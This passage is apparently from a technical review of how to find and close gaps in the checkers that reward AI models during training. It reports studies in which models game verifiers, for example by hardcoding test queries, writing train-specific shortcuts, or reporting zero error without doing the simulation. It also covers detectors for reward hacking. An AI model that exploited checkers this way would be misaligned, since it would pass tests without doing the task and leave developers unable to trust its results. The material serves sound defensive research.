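outputs. Telling 5 percent from 7 percent takes about 2,200 per arm, while telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes about 430. A study with a few hundred outputs that finds no significant rise may therefore have missed one of two fifths.

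These figures apply only if outputs are independent, but a model often repeats an error when it answers the same prompt several times. With $m$ outputs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of outputs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so 2,200 outputs become about 6,800. Using more prompts with one output each is usually better.

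Pairing the outputs by prompt can reduce the number needed, because only prompts where exactly one version of the model makes an error count as evidence of a change. If 3 percent of prompts gain an error and 1 percent lose one, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the same two-point rise.

Two checkers can also give an estimate of how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 60 errors, another finds 40, and 24 are in both sets. The second checker has found 24 of the first one's 60, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all errors, its 40 finds imply a total of 100:

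$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100.$$

Together the checkers have found 76 different errors, so about 24 of the estimated 100 remain undetected. Sampling error alone gives that total a 95 percent range of roughly 80 to 120.

The estimate is too low when the checkers tend to miss the same errors. If the outputs contain another 50 errors that neither checker can recognise, the true total is 150, but the formula still gives 100. The estimate is too high when the checkers specialise in different errors. A list of objects and a test for colours might find no errors in common, which would make the estimate infinite. False alarms also distort the estimate, so reviewers should confirm the flagged errors before calculating it.

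This estimate can be too low if both reviewers miss the same errors. Rajan's first two reviewers labelled 60 and 88 patches wrong and agreed on 56, which gives an estimated total of 94. Together they had labelled 92, so the estimate implies that they missed only about two. But both came from the same family of models and judged the same test results, so neither would have counted a bug that those tests never triggered.

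### Fuzzing a checker before training

Fuzzing means giving a program many generated inputs to find ones it mishandles. In June 2026, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied fuzzing to checkers for mathematical answers, for the structured commands models use to call other software, and for short programs. The study paired a deliberately buggy version of each checker with a stricter one and gave both the same outputs. The buggy versions accepted 83.2, 86.9 and 55.7 percent of the wrong outputs, respectively, and the strict versions accepted none.

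These rates don't show how common such bugs are, because the bugs were chosen for the study and the strict versions were designed to avoid them. The list of outputs on which the two versions disagree is more useful, because it points to the missing checks. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut wrong acceptances from 83.3 to 23.3 percent. Rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

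Using only the rewards as feedback, a search over a fixed set of output templates found an exploit in the buggy mathematics checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. When another search optimized against that checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict version of the checker accepted only 15 percent of the outputs.

The study also tested three existing open-source checkers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on the required format. A checker built on SymPy, a mathematics library, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs tested, compared with 90 for math-verify. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong commands because it couldn't read any of them. A low rate of wrong acceptances can therefore mean that a checker is strict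 or that it can read very few formats.

### Planting known errors

Another way to map a checker's coverage is to add one known error to each of several correct outputs and record which errors the checker misses. Li and Hai (July 2026) did this in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* for the equations that a solver uses to find, for example, the cheapest delivery plan. Language models can write such equations from a description in words, but the equations may run and still describe the wrong problem.

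Li and Hai's checker doesn't need to know the right answer. It changes a number in the problem, solves the equations again and looks for impossible results. Raising a budget, for instance, should never make the best plan worse. They took 326 correct sets of equations and made 6,947 faulty ones. The table gives the percentage of faulty sets detected for eight of the 11 kinds of error, with and without a human-written outline of what the equations should contain:

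| Planted error | With outline | Without outline |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the maximum instead of the minimum, or the reverse | 100 | 100 |
| A constraint points the wrong way | 73.3 | 49.6 |
| A limit ignores changes in the problem | 60.8 | 37.5 |
| A constraint is missing | 42.9 | 0 |
| One number is ten times too large | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| Two items have each other's rates | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| The whole quantity to optimize is doubled | 0 | 0 |
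| There is a superfluous constraint | 0 | 0 |

Li and Hai had proved that the last two rows would be zero. Doubling every cost leaves the best plan unchanged, so missing that error does no harm. A superfluous constraint has no effect in any of the variants the checker tries but could have an effect in others, so only new trials might detect it. Without the outline, the checker can't detect a missing constraint at all, because nothing else shows that the constraint should exist.

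Of the faulty sets that Li and Hai's checker could in principle detect, 23.8 percent still gave the right final value. An ordinary answer checker would have passed these sets, while Li and Hai's caught 40.4 percent of them.

Li and Hai's checker raised no false alarms on the 326 correct sets. A rival method flagged 54.9 percent of them because it flags a set if the result stays the same when a limit becomes extreme, which also happens in correct sets when the best plan never reaches that limit. But Li and Hai's checker needs an accurate description of what each number means to avoid false alarms. When a language model supplied that description and the equations, the checker flagged 27.6 percent of the sets that gave the right value. About three quarters of those flags came from mistakes in the description.

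In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (August 2026) planted errors in the checker itself, a program Hill had written to examine bundles of files supporting a reported result. The program had 112 statements that could reject a bundle, and Hill deleted them one at a time to see whether the program's own tests would detect each deletion. The tests missed 75. Hill had also written 16 falsified bundles to prove that the program could reject a bundle, and these caught only 10 of the deletions.

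Hill had also found four ways to forge a bundle by hand. One was to capitalise severity labels such as "critical". The program gave unknown labels no weight, so a vulnerability score of 0.45 became 0. Fixing the four problems and adding tests for them raised coverage only from 37 of 112 statements to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each rejection raised it to 112 of 119. Some of that gain was to be expected, since the new tests targeted the same deletions that Hill was counting, and the results come from one person's study of their own program. Still, they are a reason to test each of a checker's rules, including those that have never caused trouble.

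Hill also cites a study in which Delcourt and colleagues planted 547 errors in software diagrams and had language models look for them. The models found 82.4 percent of the errors across six setups.

Planted errors and simulated attacks find different gaps in checkers. Rajan altered the correct outputs of 40 scientific tasks in ways such as scaling them, adding noise and shuffling rows, then ran the 780 wrong outputs through the tasks' checkers. Five checkers accepted outputs they should have rejected. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the locations were missing. An AI agent told to attack the tasks got nothing past the checkers on 61 tasks, including four of the five whose checkers had these gaps.

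### Renaming parts of a task

A model that has learned the intended skill should also succeed on an equivalent version of the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used this idea to find shortcuts in logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It can also write "train0 goes east", which gives the right directions without explaining them, and a checker that looks only at the directions accepts both answers.

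Helff and colleagues then renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works on the renamed trains, but the statement about train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
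| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 13 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts appeared on the harder puzzles. Some looked like real rules, for example, that a train goes east if it has one of a long list of named cars.

Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but three of the eight models or settings with RLVR produced none. The models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained its own. The training experiment behind the logic example that Gupta and Joshi describe is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one.

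By the end of training, the first copy scored about 3.5 points higher on the original check than on the renamed one, on a scale of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. The second copy serves as a control, but the renamed check was both its reward and the measure of its success. That check would have missed any shortcut that survives renaming, such as a rule based on an irrelevant colour that happens to fit every example.

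### Faulty repair tests and judges

When developers find a gap, they often ask a language model to write a test that closes it. Rajan tried this on 11 coding tasks and ran each new test on the reference solution before using it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. Closer inspection of six failures revealed faults such as a wrong import path and a test that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Used as rewards, such tests would have penalised correct patches.

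Rajan also used a model to predict whether each new test would block the wrong patch it targeted. The model predicted yes 92 times. Running the tests could settle 61 of those predictions, and 31 were right. In 14 of the wrong predictions, the test rejected the reference solution, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference solution and the wrong patch. Even when Rajan first removed the tests that rejected the reference solution, the model was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. The clearest comparison covered eight tasks with known gaps. The model rated seven as repaired by the new tests, but execution confirmed only one.

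The samples are small, and the same family of models both wrote and judged the tests. The procedure worked much better when Rajan kept only tests that the reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed. A later version produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one set of training data.

Checkers written with more care also have faults. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged 28 defects while building hidden checkers for 23 large programming tasks. Of these defects, 24 made the checker reject correct work and two made it accept wrong work. The team had first blamed the model in almost every case.

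In one of the two wrong acceptances, a 134-line program that was supposed to simulate fluids received full marks without simulating anything. It copied formulas from the task description and reported its numerical error as zero, and the checker used that figure instead of calculating the error from the program's results.

To find correct work that a checker had rejected, Liu and colleagues looked for rejected answers that multiple models had given independently. In one case, three models agreed on currency figures that contradicted the reference, and the reference included a factor that the task never mentioned. In another case, four models agreed on an area but the reference was right, because two parts of the benchmark had defined the area differently. Agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove the models correct.

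### Spotting reward hacking in transcripts

Developers can also have a model read transcripts and flag reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The reported chance that a detector rates a random case of hacking as more suspicious than a random clean one ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, where guessing would give 0.5.

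The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps than on the other datasets, and their hack detection rate was 25 to 28 points lower. The number of steps may not be the only cause, because GPT-5 Nano did better on these two datasets and the datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling.

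Quan and colleagues trained a small model as a detector on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its score on five of the datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A detector trained on free-form answers scored 0.997 on similar answers but no better than chance on multiple-choice answers.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* that models detect reward hacks better when they can compare transcripts. Their dataset has 517 coding transcripts covering 54 kinds of hack, written by Claude Opus 4.5 and checked by software engineers. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it saw them in groups, on a measure that accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms. Models had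 more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than hacks visible in the form of the code.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of hacks and flags 3.5 percent of clean transcripts, the rate for Qwen 3.5 Flash. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hack, it flags 90 of those 100 and about 350 clean ones. People would have to review the flagged transcripts before using them to estimate how much the model hacks.

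A perfect detector of hacking could still miss errors that a model displaces without hacking, such as the blender that the captioning model invented.

### When the wider checker becomes the reward

Widening a checker can remove the errors it newly covers. The larger caption vocabulary left few invented objects of any kind, a reward for content stopped one-word answers, and the renamed check removed the shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' puzzles. But every checker leaves something unchecked. The larger caption vocabulary, for example, omits colours and positions.

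SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of them. One of these patches was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The same attack was not run on the old version, so it is unclear how much the repairs helped.

Widening a checker's coverage can still be worthwhile even if some errors move outside it, because the remaining errors may be rarer, less harmful or harder for a model to learn. Developers can't determine this from the wider checker's score, because once that checker provides the reward, it is no longer held out. They need another checker that looks for errors outside its coverage.

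The way a new checker enters the reward also matters. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained an image generator on a reward that included predicted human preferences. They examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults, garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic pictures where the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault and tried two ways of using them. One paid the model extra for avoiding the faults. The other was a veto. If $z$ is the preference reward and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the veto changes the reward to

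$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0).$$

A picture with a fault therefore loses any positive preference reward, but a picture without one gains nothing extra. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with the original generator that the trained one won, according to two model judges:

| Preference reward | Judge | No detectors | Extra reward | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.2 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
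| Arena | GPT-5.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 56.7 |
| PickScore | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.1 | 41.9 | 57.1 |
| PickScore | GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 41.1 | 58.5 |

The extra reward made the model clearly worse. Ban and colleagues argue that it gave the model a new target to exploit, though they don't report which new faults appeared. The veto avoided that damage, but it beat the version without detectors in only one of four comparisons, by 0.6 points.

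With the Arena reward, the version trained without detectors clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of 1,000 prompts, and the version trained with the veto clearly lost on 234. Both versions clearly lost on only 92 of the same prompts. The failures may have moved to other prompts, but some of the change could be chance, since each version comes from a single training run.

Developers can also weaken a held-out checker without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 5 percent, and developers measure each on 400 outputs. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3 percent. Measuring the chosen version again on new prompts removes this bias, as long as developers don't use the new result to choose again.
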